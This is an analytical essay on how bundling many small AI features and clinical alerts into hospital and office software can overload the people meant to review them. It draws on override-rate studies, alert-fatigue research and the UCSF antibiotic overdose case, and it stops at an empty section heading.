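# How embedding many small AI features in institutional workflows can erode oversight

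## Small AI features in everyday institutional software, and who checks them

An embedded AI feature is an AI function built into software that people already use for their work, such as a hospital's record system, a programmer's code editor or an office email program. Most of these features do one small job, such as raising an alert, computing a risk score, summarising a document, drafting a reply or requesting approval for the next step. Institutions tend to treat each one as low-stakes, largely because a person checks the output before it has any effect. It is less clear how well that check works when the same few people have to review everything that dozens of features produce.

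By ten o'clock on an ordinary morning, a hospital physician may have acted as the safeguard for five different software features, some of them many times. When the physician prescribes an antibiotic, the record system warns that it may interact with the patient's blood thinner, and the physician decides whether the warning matters. The ward list shows a score for each patient's risk of deteriorating, which the physician should weigh before choosing whom to see first. The software drafts a reply to a patient's message about a blood test, for the physician to edit and send. Before the first clinic appointment, an AI summary condenses eleven years of notes into half a page, but the physician is still responsible for knowing what the chart contains. After the appointment, the software suggests a billing code, and the physician confirms it.

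The physician is hypothetical, but hospitals use all of these features. At Memorial Hermann, a Houston hospital system, an assistant called Art drafts notes to patients about their lab and imaging results, and clinicians review, edit and personalise the drafts (Memorial Hermann, 2026). Art comes from Epic, the largest US maker of electronic health records. Patients sent 32% fewer follow-up messages about results when clinicians started from Art's draft, so the feature plausibly does some good. HealthTech's *A Guide to Common AI Features for EHR Platforms* (2026) lists drafted replies, sepsis warnings and billing tools among the functions that major record systems now offer. In the guide, Christopher Sharp, chief medical information officer at Stanford Health Care, says humans should remain central to reviewing the output.

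In hospitals, clinical decision support (CDS) is software that gives clinicians patient-specific alerts, reminders or advice inside the medical record. An alert is a message that appears without the clinician asking for it, sometimes as a pop-up that blocks the next step until the clinician responds. To override an alert is to dismiss it or carry on without following its advice. Many alerts, including drug-interaction warnings, run on fixed rules and use no machine learning. They are still relevant here because clinicians face much the same task in responding to them as to AI features, and because researchers have studied alerts for far longer than generative AI.

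### Three conditions for real oversight

Human oversight is a person's real ability to notice, judge and correct what an automated system produces. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define it as a deliberate activity in which people monitor an AI system and intervene when its outputs, its processes or the way people use it create a risk. They judge its effectiveness by whether harms become rarer and less severe. On their account, a reviewer has to monitor the system, understand enough to recognise when action is needed, and have enough control to carry it out.

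Reviewers can't check an output they don't notice. A risk score in a column that nobody opens gets no oversight, even if hospital policy requires clinicians to consider it.

The reviewer also has to be able to judge the output, which is harder than it looks when the output is a summary. A summary that leaves out a hospital stay reads just as smoothly as one that includes it. The physician can catch the omission only by reading the chart, which is the work the summary is meant to save. In Epic's survey of users of this feature, 68% said that summaries drawing on notes from other institutions had shown them information they would not otherwise have found, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026). That is a real benefit if it is also found outside a vendor's survey. But it also suggests that many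 of those users would not have read the underlying notes, which would have made it hard for them to check the summary.

Finally, the reviewer has to be able to change the result. A physician can rewrite a drafted reply in seconds but usually cannot change the threshold at which a sepsis score turns red. When the score raises a false alarm, the physician can only disregard it, and the same false alarm can recur the next day. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

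Naming a reviewer does not by itself meet any of these conditions. All three also take time, which Gaube and colleagues count among the organisational factors that oversight depends on, and each additional feature takes up more of it. The physician's checks that morning are all on single outputs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish the people who correct such outputs as they appear from those who monitor a system's behaviour in aggregate and can have it retrained or redesigned.

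### How the features arrive

Some AI tools come as separate purchases, and these get the most scrutiny. A hospital that buys software to flag urgent scans for its radiologists has to sign a contract, and a committee usually examines the product first. At a July 2026 meeting of about 50 health-system executives, academics and sponsors, one leader said such purchases were followed by physician training on the new notifications and by new governance and compliance structures. The business case had included none of these costs. Digital Health Insights' *Health systems stood up AI governance for launch* (2026), which reports the meeting, concludes that such review before launch now exists almost everywhere and works.

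Vendors also bundle AI features into products that an institution already pays for. Epic's chief executive, Judy Faulkner, told customers in August 2026 that the company had 120 AI features available out of the box, Fierce Healthcare reported. The practice is also common outside medicine. In January 2025, Google began adding about twenty AI features to its business office plans, spread across email, documents, spreadsheets, slides, video meetings, file storage and chat (Google, 2025). It stopped selling such features as add-ons and adjusted the price of the plans, so an office that had decided against buying AI got it anyway. Administrators can restrict the features, but unless someone decides to do so, the office gets them without anyone having decided to buy them.

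A feature can also switch on with an update. athenahealth, which sells record software mainly to small and independent practices, presents this as a selling point. In *New athenaOne features arrive in Spring 2026 release* (2026), the company tells customers that they "didn't have to do a thing", because every practice receives every update automatically, across more than 170,000 clinicians. That release included an AI-determined copay amount, AI that extracts patient details from incoming documents, and AI that moves advertising and spam faxes out of the staff's queue. The fax filter is a good test of the first condition for oversight. If it mistakes a referral for an advertisement, the staff who would have caught the mistake never see it unless someone looks through the discarded faxes. The company sends notices and training material before each release, but telling practices about a change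 does not mean they have decided to adopt it. Some changes are also larger than a fax filter. athenahealth has said that its new scribe, which drafts notes, diagnoses and prescriptions, will reach customers through routine updates at no extra cost.

These routes overlap. HealthTech points out that many features which look native to a record system depend on outside companies, and a hospital committee may still have to activate a bundled feature. Participants in the July meeting worried about the features that no committee sees, which switch on inside finance systems, personnel systems and other products already under contract. Jennifer McCaney, chief innovation officer at UCLA Health, argued there that no health system can monitor all of them. This is one executive's judgement at a conference, though she has less reason than a vendor to exaggerate.

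### How common they are

The best current figures come from the American Hospital Association's yearly survey of hospital information technology. In *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals, collected between April and October 2025 and weighted to represent the country. They found that 81% of hospitals used some form of AI, 69% used predictive AI (which estimates the chance of an event, such as a readmission) and 77% used generative AI (which produces text). Hospitals with any AI reported an average of 9.4 of the 16 uses on the survey's list, which includes most of the uses in the physician's morning.

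| Feature in the morning | Nearest use in the survey | Share of US hospitals, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Drug alert | AI for clinical decision support | 54% |
| Risk score | Predicting inpatients' health or risks | 70% |
| Drafted reply | Generating patient-portal messages | 42% |
| Chart summary | Summarising the chart for nursing handoff | 33% |
| Billing code | Generating or suggesting codes from the chart | 45% |

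Hospitals' use of generative AI integrated with their electronic health records roughly doubled in a year. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals used it in 2024 and another 24.7% planned to start within a year. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, slightly above what hospitals had planned. Using the headline figure of 77% overstates the growth a little, because that figure is not limited to AI integrated with the record system.

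These counts are a poor measure of the load on any one person. A "use" in the survey is a category that may include several features, and a nurse on one ward encounters only some of the features the hospital runs. The totals also depend heavily on what is counted. The market-research firm Eliciting Insights polled executives at 120 health systems, and only half reported three or more AI "applications", according to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI* (2026). Duke Health, by contrast, manages more than 100 algorithms, its head of AI evaluation said in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026). A single feature can also be used heavily. Epic reports that clinicians use its chart summary more than 16 million times a month, nearly three times as often as in November 2025.

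Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026), a paper from a firm that sells audits of clinical AI, repeats the widely used figure that 80% of US hospitals using AI use models from their record vendor. The figure comes from the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey and covers only predictive AI. Among hospitals that used predictive models, 80% got at least some of them from the vendor. Many of the same hospitals also bought models elsewhere (52%) or built their own (50%). Everson and colleagues found 78% in a slightly wider group of hospitals from the same survey. In the 2025 data, 75% of hospitals using any kind of AI get some from their record vendor. Among those using generative AI, 61% get it from the record vendor and 85% from outside companies.

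A hospital's record vendor is a common source of AI but far from the only one. Richwine and colleagues found that hospitals using their record vendor's AI reported about 2.5 more uses of AI than hospitals that did not, after adjusting for size, ownership and other characteristics. A one-time survey cannot show that the vendor's tools caused the difference, since hospitals keen on AI may adopt it from any source.

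Idem Labs goes further and claims that 70 to 80% of AI deployments are switched on by default. It attributes this figure to its own analysis but does not show the calculation. The hospital survey cannot confirm or refute the figure, because its questions on AI cover who built a model and what the hospital uses it for, not how it came to be switched on. The actual share appears to be unknown.

### The argument in five steps

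The case that many small features together erode oversight runs as follows.

1. The more outputs a person has to check, the less scrutiny each one gets.
2. The effect crosses from one feature to another, so that a flood of billing prompts, say, makes the physician less careful with drug alerts. Such an effect of one feature on how people respond to another is called spillover.
3. The lost scrutiny would have caught errors that matter.
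4. The errors that get through add up across features, or interact and make each other worse.
5. Nobody watches the total.

If all five hold, the institution carries a systemic risk, meaning a risk to the whole that reviews of single features do not reveal. A little arithmetic shows why such reviews could miss it. Suppose feature *i* produces *n*ᵢ outputs a day, a share *e*ᵢ of them are wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *c*ᵢ of the wrong ones. The errors that get through each day are then

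Σ *n*ᵢ *e*ᵢ (1 − *c*ᵢ).

Suppose the physician uses five features that each produce 20 outputs a day, and 2% of the outputs are wrong. That makes two errors a day. A reviewer who catches 90% of them lets one through in a five-day week, and a reviewer who catches 60% lets four through. These numbers are invented. In the example, more errors get through when the catch rate falls, even though no feature has become less accurate, and an evaluation of any one feature would still find a 2% error rate. A pilot study would also tend to measure *c*ᵢ while the feature was new and few others competed for the reviewer's attention. Steps 1 and 2 amount to the claim that *c*ᵢ falls as the total number of outputs from all the features grows.

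Each step can fail separately, with different consequences. If step 2 fails, each vendor can repair its own feature and the total needs no special attention. Sceptics have most reason to challenge step 3. If most of the alerts that clinicians dismiss are useless, dismissing them quickly is a sensible use of time and sacrifices little safety. And if somebody does watch the total, the remaining problem is an ordinary management one that the institution can see and act on.

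Most of the evidence on these steps comes from medicine. Hospitals have used alerts for decades, and their record systems log how clinicians respond, so researchers have a lot of data. Research on AI drafts is newer, and research on AI agents that ask for approval before acting is newer still.

Findings about alerts do not automatically apply to drafts, because inattention has different effects. A physician who ignores an alert follows their own plan and loses only the warning, while one who barely reads a draft sends the AI's words, mistakes included, under their own name. The causes of inattention probably differ as well. The usual explanation of alert fatigue, a term whose definition researchers dispute, is that people tune out alerts because so many are irrelevant. A drafting tool that is nearly always right instead gives users reason to stop checking, which psychologists call automation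 complacency. An overridden alert also leaves an entry in a log, whereas a draft that someone approved after careful reading can look exactly like one that nobody read.

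## What it means when users override an alert

Clinicians override most medication alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reviewed 44 studies of alerts warning that two medicines may be harmful together. It estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these alerts, with rates in single studies from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of medication alerts of all kinds and found override rates between 46.2% and 96.2%.

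An override can mean that the human check worked, so an override rate of four in five does not show that the check fails that often. Suppose the record system warns that a patient is allergic to a painkiller, but the physician knows that the patient has taken it for years without trouble. The physician judges the alert to be wrong and prescribes the drug anyway. The log records an override, just as it would if a colleague had dismissed the alert without reading it.

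### Counting alerts, overrides, mistakes and injuries

Researchers measure how many alerts fire, what share of them clinicians override, what share of those overrides are appropriate, and how many patients come to harm. These measures can change independently. If a hospital switches off a thousand useless alerts, its override rate will fall, though its clinicians may be no more attentive than before.

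An override counts as appropriate if expert reviewers judge that it was correct for that patient. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, each research team wrote its own criteria for each type of alert, drawing on guidelines and clinical experience. Pharmacists, physicians or nurses then compared the prescriber's reason for the override with the patient's chart. Reviewers within a study mostly agreed (kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, ranged from 0.79 to 0.97), so they applied their criteria consistently, though another hospital's criteria might have given a different answer. Across studies, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 29.4% to 100%. O'Sullivan and colleagues found a similar spread for interaction alerts, with 3.2% to over 90% of overrides judged inappropriate, so an average would mean little.

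The table gives figures that Poly and colleagues report for intensive-care patients in 2016 and 2017. The last column is the override rate multiplied by the share of overrides that were inappropriate. That result is valid only if the reviewed overrides were typical of the rest.

| Subject of the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides that were appropriate | Inappropriate overrides per 100 alerts |
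|---|---|---|---|
| Dose | 96.8% | 43.9% | 54 |
| Drug interaction | 91.9% | 82.0% | 17 |
| Drug allergy | 83.6% | 83.4% | 14 |
| Kidney function | 97.1% | 87.5% | 12 |
| Drugs unsuitable for older patients | 2.3% | 14.3% | 2 |

Clinicians overrode nearly every kidney alert, and reviewers agreed with seven in eight of those decisions. Clinicians followed almost every alert about older patients, and the few overrides were mostly mistakes. The dose alerts produced by far the most bad decisions per hundred alerts, but someone would miss this by looking only at override rates, which were highest for kidney alerts, or only at appropriateness, which was lowest for alerts about older patients.

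A high rate of appropriate overrides does not show that users read the alerts. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 382 alerts from an emergency department and found only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. A physician who dismissed all 382 unread would have been right about 354 of them, or nearly 93%. The study selected 20 drugs whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the share of relevant alerts in the department as a whole was probably higher. A physician can also read an alert carefully and still make the wrong decision.

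There is much less evidence on harm. Only five of the 44 studies in O'Sullivan and colleagues' review examined clinical outcomes, as did five of the 23 in Poly and colleagues' review. All five in the latter review found more adverse drug events (injuries from a medicine) after inappropriate overrides. This is consistent with alerts preventing injuries when clinicians heed them, but it doesn't prove that they do. Sicker patients take more drugs, set off more alerts and suffer more injuries regardless of how clinicians respond to the alerts.

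### The inpatient study by Nanji and colleagues

Nanji and colleagues (2018) studied three years of medication alerts at a 793-bed teaching hospital, where clinicians overrode nearly 340,000, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients* (2019), a summary on the US government's patient-safety site. Clinicians overrode 73.3% of the alerts about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate drugs. Reviewers judged about 60% of overrides appropriate, but this varied widely by type of alert. They agreed with 98% of overrides for duplicate-drug alerts, 96.5% for allergy alerts, 82.5% for suggestions to switch to a drug on the hospital's approved list, and 62% for interaction alerts. They agreed with only 26.4% of overrides when the alert suggested a different medication because of the patient's age, and 2.2% when it did so because of kidney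 function.

The two headline figures probably describe different sets of alerts. Reviewers agreed with at least 62% of overrides in each of the three types behind the 73.3%, so the average of 60% almost certainly includes the age and kidney alerts too. Multiplying the two figures would therefore give a misleading overall rate of bad overrides. Poly and colleagues list the same study with an override rate of 46.2%, presumably because they counted a wider set of alerts. A hospital's override rate can evidently differ by nearly thirty percentage points depending on which alerts are counted.

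Inappropriate overrides are also easy to mistake for injuries. The study found that 40% of all overrides were inappropriate, rising to more than 75% in certain categories of alert. The headline of Livernois's trade-press report on the study, *75% of medication alert overrides pose harm to patients*, turns the higher figure into a claim that three-quarters of all overrides endangered a patient, which the study did not find.

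How far the results generalise depends on the type of alert. The hospital used an older system it had built itself, and AHRQ PSNet warns that the findings may not carry over to the commercial systems most hospitals now use. The allergy result looks fairly solid. In a second study, of more than 150,000 allergy warnings (also summarised by AHRQ PSNet, 2019), clinicians overrode 81% of inpatient warnings and 77% of outpatient warnings, and reviewers judged more than 96% of the overrides appropriate. However, the second study is weaker confirmation than it appears, because the two studies share authors and cover overlapping years.

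Reviewers rejected nearly every override of a kidney alert in Nanji and colleagues' study, but accepted 87.5% of them in the intensive-care figures above. The difference is probably due to what triggers the alerts. Almost any override will be a mistake if the system raises a kidney alert only when the drug is clearly unsuitable, whereas almost any override will be right if it raises one for every minor abnormality.

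Interaction alerts fall in between, with wide variation. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs*, by Slight and colleagues, studied primary-care practices that had already screened out many unimportant interaction alerts. It reviewed eight overrides from each of the 62 prescribers who overrode alerts most often. Even among these prescribers, 68.2% of the overrides were appropriate. The inappropriate ones exposed patients to risks including sharp falls in blood pressure, heart damage and serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction to certain drug combinations.

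Edrees and colleagues (2020) found a worse result with a newly installed commercial system. AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides* reports that clinicians overrode nearly 96% of more than 16,000 interaction alerts, and that reviewers judged 45.4% of the overrides appropriate. There were 5.1 adverse drug events for every 100 overrides. For the high-priority interactions, clinicians overrode 87% of alerts, and reviewers judged 0.5% of those overrides appropriate. Unless the reviewers' criteria were far too strict, clinicians were not sensibly ignoring unhelpful alerts when they overrode the high-priority ones.

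### Overload and desensitization

The usual explanation for bad overrides is alert fatigue, in which people respond less even to important alerts because they get too many or because too few are relevant. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguished two mechanisms that could cause it.

One possible explanation is cognitive overload. The amount of work, its complexity and the effort of telling informative alerts from uninformative ones all use up a clinician's limited capacity to process information. If overload is the cause, clinicians should respond worse to all alerts, even ones they have never seen before, on busy days and with complicated patients, and recover when the load falls. The source of the load should also matter little, so twenty billing prompts would reduce a physician's attention to drug alerts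 about as much as twenty more drug alerts would.

Desensitization occurs when a clinician has seen the same alert many times, with nothing bad following, and stops reacting to it. If desensitization explains overrides, clinicians should respond less to an alert the more often they have seen it, on quiet days as well as busy ones. They should mostly still pay attention to new alerts, unless they come to treat all alerts alike because they look alike.

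The distinction between overload and desensitization matters because overload would cause spillover between features, while desensitization mostly would not. Studies of how responses change with the number of alerts can help separate the two mechanisms.

Doctors describe both desensitization and overload. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors at ten Australian hospitals. One called alerts "just part of the furniture". Another recalled reading an alert properly the first time and afterwards knowing only that it was not relevant. Several described a habit that broke when they made an error or changed roles, and then returned. These accounts fit desensitization. Other doctors were worn down by the time and effort of working out what an alert meant and how to respond, which is closer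 to overload.

Some of the doctors recognised familiar alerts by their title or colour, dismissed them within a moment and did not feel fatigued, so quick dismissal can evidently be a skill. Interviews with 20 volunteers can show that these experiences exist, but not how common they are or whether the quick dismissals were right.

In the intensive-care figures, override rates ranged from 2.3% to 97.1% depending on the type of alert, so clinicians were clearly distinguishing between types. If fatigue had made them stop looking at alerts altogether, the rates would have been similar across types. They may still have been inattentive within a type, dismissing one important dose alert along with fifty pointless ones.

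### Measuring alert fatigue

Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined how researchers establish that alert fatigue is present. They assumed that systematic reviews would contain standard definitions, and gathered 22 reviews that reported some measurement of alerts. Only one gave an operational definition, meaning explicit criteria for identifying fatigue. That review, by Kane-Gill and colleagues (2017), used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue, so it measured the supposed cause instead of the effect.

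The other reviews reported figures without connecting them to a definition. Of all 22 reviews, 12 reported the number of alerts, 10 the override rate and 10 the acceptance rate, but only 3 reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate. Readers of most of this literature therefore cannot tell whether a hospital's clinicians are skilfully filtering out bad alerts or have given up reading them.

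In a study that Ray and colleagues discuss, interaction alerts had the highest rate of inappropriate overrides but not the highest rate of overrides overall. They suggest that prescribers may have underestimated interactions more than other risks, perhaps because the danger was poorly explained in the alerts. If so, stating the severity more clearly could work better than making the alerts more selective, which might do little good and could suppress some that matter.

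Ray and colleagues propose measuring alert fatigue as a statistically significant, sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after controlling for other influences. An appropriate response can mean following an alert that matters or overriding one that does not. To apply the measure, a hospital would have experts rate clinicians' responses during an initial period, repeat the ratings over the following months, and adjust for influences such as seasonal changes in workload. A high override rate would no longer count as fatigue by itself. Ray and colleagues present the proposal as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

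The measure has practical drawbacks. Expert chart review is expensive, and a hospital that has run the same alerts for ten years no longer has a clean baseline. The measure could also miss the loss of attention it is meant to detect when few alerts matter. If 2% of alerts matter, a clinician who responds perfectly scores 100%, and one who dismisses everything unread still scores 98%. Researchers could easily dismiss that two-point difference as noise. Scoring only the responses to alerts that matter would reveal the loss, because the score would fall from 100% to zero, but reviewers would have to go through about fifty charts to find each such alert.

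Newton and colleagues object to measuring alert fatigue by behaviour alone, because fatigue is a mental state and is poorly captured by overrides and response times. They recommend also asking clinicians about it. For judging oversight, though, how clinicians respond to important alerts seems to matter more than how tired of alerts they feel.

### When ignoring alerts makes sense

Perhaps clinicians who skip alerts are simply making good use of their time. Reading an alert is worthwhile if

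*p* × *H* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the alert matters, *H* is the harm that reading it would avoid, and *c* is the cost of reading it. For a clinician who cannot tell in advance which alerts matter, *p* is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that turn out to be right or useful. Those two words can come apart. An interaction warning may be pharmacologically correct and still useless to a physician who already monitors the patient for that very interaction.

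Suppose a physician gets 1,000 alerts, 20 of which matter, so *p* is 2%. At 20 seconds each, reading them all takes about 5.6 hours, or about 17 minutes for each alert that matters. Reading them is justified only if the average harm avoided is worth more than 17 minutes of the physician's time. This condition is easy to meet if the alert prevents a cardiac arrest, but much harder if it prevents a mild stomach ache and the physician could otherwise spend those 17 minutes with another patient.

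Published estimates can be better or worse than this. In the emergency department, where 7.3% of alerts were relevant, clinicians would read for about four and a half minutes per relevant alert, at the same 20 seconds each. Pharmaceutical Press cites research by van der Sijs and colleagues suggesting that it may take as many as 300 alerts, or 100 minutes of reading, to avoid one adverse event.

A low PPV does not require bad software, because serious problems are rare. By Bayes' rule,

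PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)].

Sensitivity is the share of problem prescriptions that trigger an alert, specificity is the share of harmless prescriptions that don't trigger one, and prevalence is the share of all prescriptions that have a problem. If 1% of prescriptions have a serious problem, and sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, the positive predictive value (PPV), or the share of alerts that flag a real problem, is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. Although the system would classify 90% of prescriptions correctly, eleven of every twelve alerts would be false alarms.

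Trials give the sceptic some further support. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) combined eight studies, with 43,413 patients, that compared care with and without interaction alerts. The alerts made some difference to prescribing, with an odds ratio of 2.08 (1 would mean no effect). But they did not significantly reduce the harmful interactions they were meant to prevent (odds ratio 0.86, 95% confidence interval 0.56 to 1.34). If the alerts do little to help patients, clinicians lose little by ignoring them.

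This evidence is weaker than it looks. The confidence interval runs from a 44% reduction in the odds of harm to a 34% increase. The studies also measured the effect of installing alerts, which clinicians presumably overrode at the usual high rates. They cannot show what the alerts would have achieved if clinicians had read them, so a null result could mean that the alerts were useless or that they were useful but clinicians ignored them.

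The objection still holds against treating a high override rate as misconduct or proof of danger, because quick dismissal is often reasonable where most alerts are irrelevant. But justifying the clinician's behavior doesn't make the institution's safeguard work. If physicians are right to dismiss a feature's alerts unread, they are not providing the check they are supposed to provide, and the institution should stop relying on it.

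### The rare serious alert

Ignoring every alert can be right in most cases and still fail badly in a rare, serious one. Suppose that, of the 20 alerts that matter in the example, 19 would spare a patient minor discomfort and one would prevent a death. A physician who dismissed all 1,000 alerts would be right 980 times, so an audit would rate 98% of the overrides as appropriate even though one of them allowed a preventable death.

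In principle the reading rule allows for this, since a single death should greatly raise the average value of *H*. But clinicians have to estimate *p* and *H* from experience, which is a poor guide to rare events. Pharmaceutical Press cites a US analysis of 279,476 prescriptions that triggered alerts, which found that the alerts had probably prevented 402 adverse drug events. Of these, 49 were potentially serious, or about one per 5,700 alerts. At that rate, a clinician who has seen 2,000 alerts has about a 70% chance of never having seen one that prevented a serious injury. The ratio is rough, and it leaves out injuries that dismissed alerts could have prevented. Still, many clinicians could truthfully report that they had never seen an alert prevent serious harm, and they could each conclude that ignoring alerts is safe.

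Habit makes this worse. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* describes how false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians also pass over true alerts. The rational defence of ignoring alerts no longer applies at that point, because the clinician is no longer weighing anything. A quick glance would be enough to catch serious alerts if they looked different from trivial ones, but in many systems they do not.

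A well-documented case happened in 2013 at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF). Robert Wachter, a physician there, later told the story in a book, *The Digital Doctor*. A 16-year-old with a rare genetic disease was due to get one antibiotic pill of 160 milligrams. For children under 40 kilograms, however, the record system's default unit was milligrams per kilogram, as EyeWorld explains. The order went in as 160 milligrams for every kilogram of the boy's weight, which came to 38.5 pills. (Accounts of the case round this to a 38-fold or a 39-fold overdose.)

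A pop-up alert appeared, but the ordering physician dismissed it, largely because colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts", according to AHRQ PSNet's *Alert fatigue*. She was a trainee who had found the alerts a constant nuisance. Wachter writes in *The Doctor*, a chapter of his book, that even an order to give a feverish child Tylenol every four hours set one off. The pharmacist who processed the antibiotic order and the nurse who gave the pills also ignored alerts, Wachter said in the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015). The system did not distinguish a serious error from a trivial one, and all three people saw what they expected to see. The nurse told Wachter she had thought "what a good kid he is" for taking so many pills, according to WGBH's *When technology and patient care collide* (2016).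 Hours later the boy had a grand mal seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

The colleagues' advice was probably sound for most of the alerts the trainee would ever see, which makes the case a good illustration of a policy that works on average. It also shows how three human checks can provide much less protection than three independent ones, since the pharmacist and the nurse faced the same kind of alerts and may have assumed that someone before them had looked. But the case became famous because it was extraordinary, so we can't infer from it how often such errors happen. A different default unit could also have prevented the overdose, without anyone having to read a warning.

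In another case, a patient died after a similar override. CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a patient who moved to a rehabilitation facility with an order for ten times the intended dose of digoxin, a heart drug. The facility's pharmacist entered the dose and got a warning that it exceeded the daily maximum. Hospital policy was to call the ordering physician about any such discrepancy. The pharmacist overrode the warning without calling, and a nurse recorded the tenfold dose as given. The pharmacist may have acted out of alert fatigue, haste or a mistaken belief that the dose was right, and the override log entry would look the same in each case.

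## How the number of alerts changes the response to each one

If alert fatigue contributes to errors like the digoxin overdose, then a clinician's response to one alert must depend on how many others they have been getting. Researchers can test this first step of the argument by comparing clinicians who get many alerts with clinicians who get few. Step 2 is harder to test because the extra alerts have to come from a different feature.

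### More reminders, lower acceptance

Ancker and colleagues, who distinguished overload from desensitization, tested for both in data from a network of community health centres in and around New York City. The data included about 1.27 million clinical reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary-care clinicians between January 2010 and June 2013. The reminders recommended routine care, such as a flu vaccine or a cancer screening, and usually appeared when a clinician opened a patient's record. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders a year and accepted about one in five.

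Clinicians who got more reminders per visit accepted a smaller share of them. After the researchers adjusted for how ill the patients were and for other differences, acceptance was 30% lower in relative terms for each extra reminder per visit (for example, 14% instead of 20%). About a quarter of the reminders were repeats, which the same clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats.

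The 30% fall in acceptance implies that the number of reminders clinicians acted on hardly changed. The median was 3.2 reminders per visit. At 20% acceptance, a clinician acts on 0.64 reminders per visit, and with one more reminder and 14% acceptance, the figure is 0.59. The number could stay roughly constant because time and attention are limited and each new reminder crowds out another, or because the extra reminders are worthless and clinicians are right to skip them. Ancker and colleagues had more than a million alerts, too many for experts to review, so their data do not show which explanation is correct.

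The result on repeats may partly reflect reverse causation. A vaccine reminder presumably returns at the next visit if nobody gives the vaccine, so clinicians who ignore reminders will see more repeats. Clinicians who had overridden a reminder the first time also overrode 87.9% of its later appearances for that patient, compared with 51.9% for those who had accepted it. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. This could be habit, but a physician who has already decided that a warning doesn't apply to a patient has little reason to reconsider.

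Clinicians with more visits per year accepted reminders at about the same rate as the rest. This is some evidence against overload as an explanation, but visits per year probably reflects whether clinicians work full-time more than how rushed they are, and the researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions. One junior doctor whom Newton and colleagues interviewed said that alert fatigue came in waves, when the hospital was busy and tasks had built up, which a yearly total would not show.

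Ancker and colleagues also found no sign of desensitization. They followed six reminders that the health centres introduced during the study, expecting acceptance to peak early and then decline if clinicians were becoming desensitized. Only one reminder, which recommended flu vaccines for patients over 65, followed that pattern, probably because patients who came in late in the season had already been vaccinated elsewhere. But six reminders are a small sample, and these clinicians were already getting thousands of others, so any desensitization to reminders in general may have happened before the new ones arrived. A study by Embi and Leonard, which Ancker and colleagues cite, found however that physicians' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

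Clinicians who got more drug alerts also accepted more reminders, which were a separate feature of the same record system. Reminder acceptance was 91% higher for each extra drug alert per visit, whereas strong spillover between the two features should have lowered it. Acceptance of drug alerts was also higher when there were more reminders, but clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of drug alerts, so there was little to measure. Ancker and colleagues suspect that a hidden difference between patients explains the reminder result, since people who take many drugs set off more drug alerts and tend to have complex conditions. Drug alerts therefore probably do not make clinicians more attentive to reminders. Still, the result does not fit well with the simplest version of step 2, in which every alert of any kind draws on the same supply of attention.

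### Studies that found no link

Some earlier work found no relationship between the number of alerts and the percentage that clinicians overrode. Ancker and colleagues cite an influential review by van der Sijs and colleagues (2006) that found no such relationship across studies. Bryant and colleagues (2014) also found none.

These null results deserve some weight, but override rates are an imprecise measure of how the number of alerts affects clinicians' responses. Hospitals with many alerts differ from those with few in many other ways, including the quality of their alerts and the kinds of patients they treat. Also, where clinicians already override nine alerts in ten, the rate has little room to rise if the hospital adds more.

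Override rates are just as blunt a measure in studies that seem to support step 1. At a children's hospital, pharmacists overrode 93% of alerts before the hospital retired irrelevant drug-interaction alerts and 86% afterwards. The rate could have fallen this much even if pharmacists read the remaining alerts no more carefully than before. Suppose they overrode 930 of 1,000 alerts, and the hospital then removed 500 that they always overrode. With no change in behaviour, they would override 430 of the remaining 500, which is 86%.

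A small study by Miller and colleagues (2011), also cited by Ancker and colleagues, is harder to explain in this way because experts reviewed the charts to identify inappropriate overrides. The only factor associated with those overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is the pattern step 1 predicts, and it concerns mistakes rather than overrides in general. The alerts were all about interactions with one drug, warfarin, so the finding may not extend to other kinds of alerts.

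### How long people look at a pop-up

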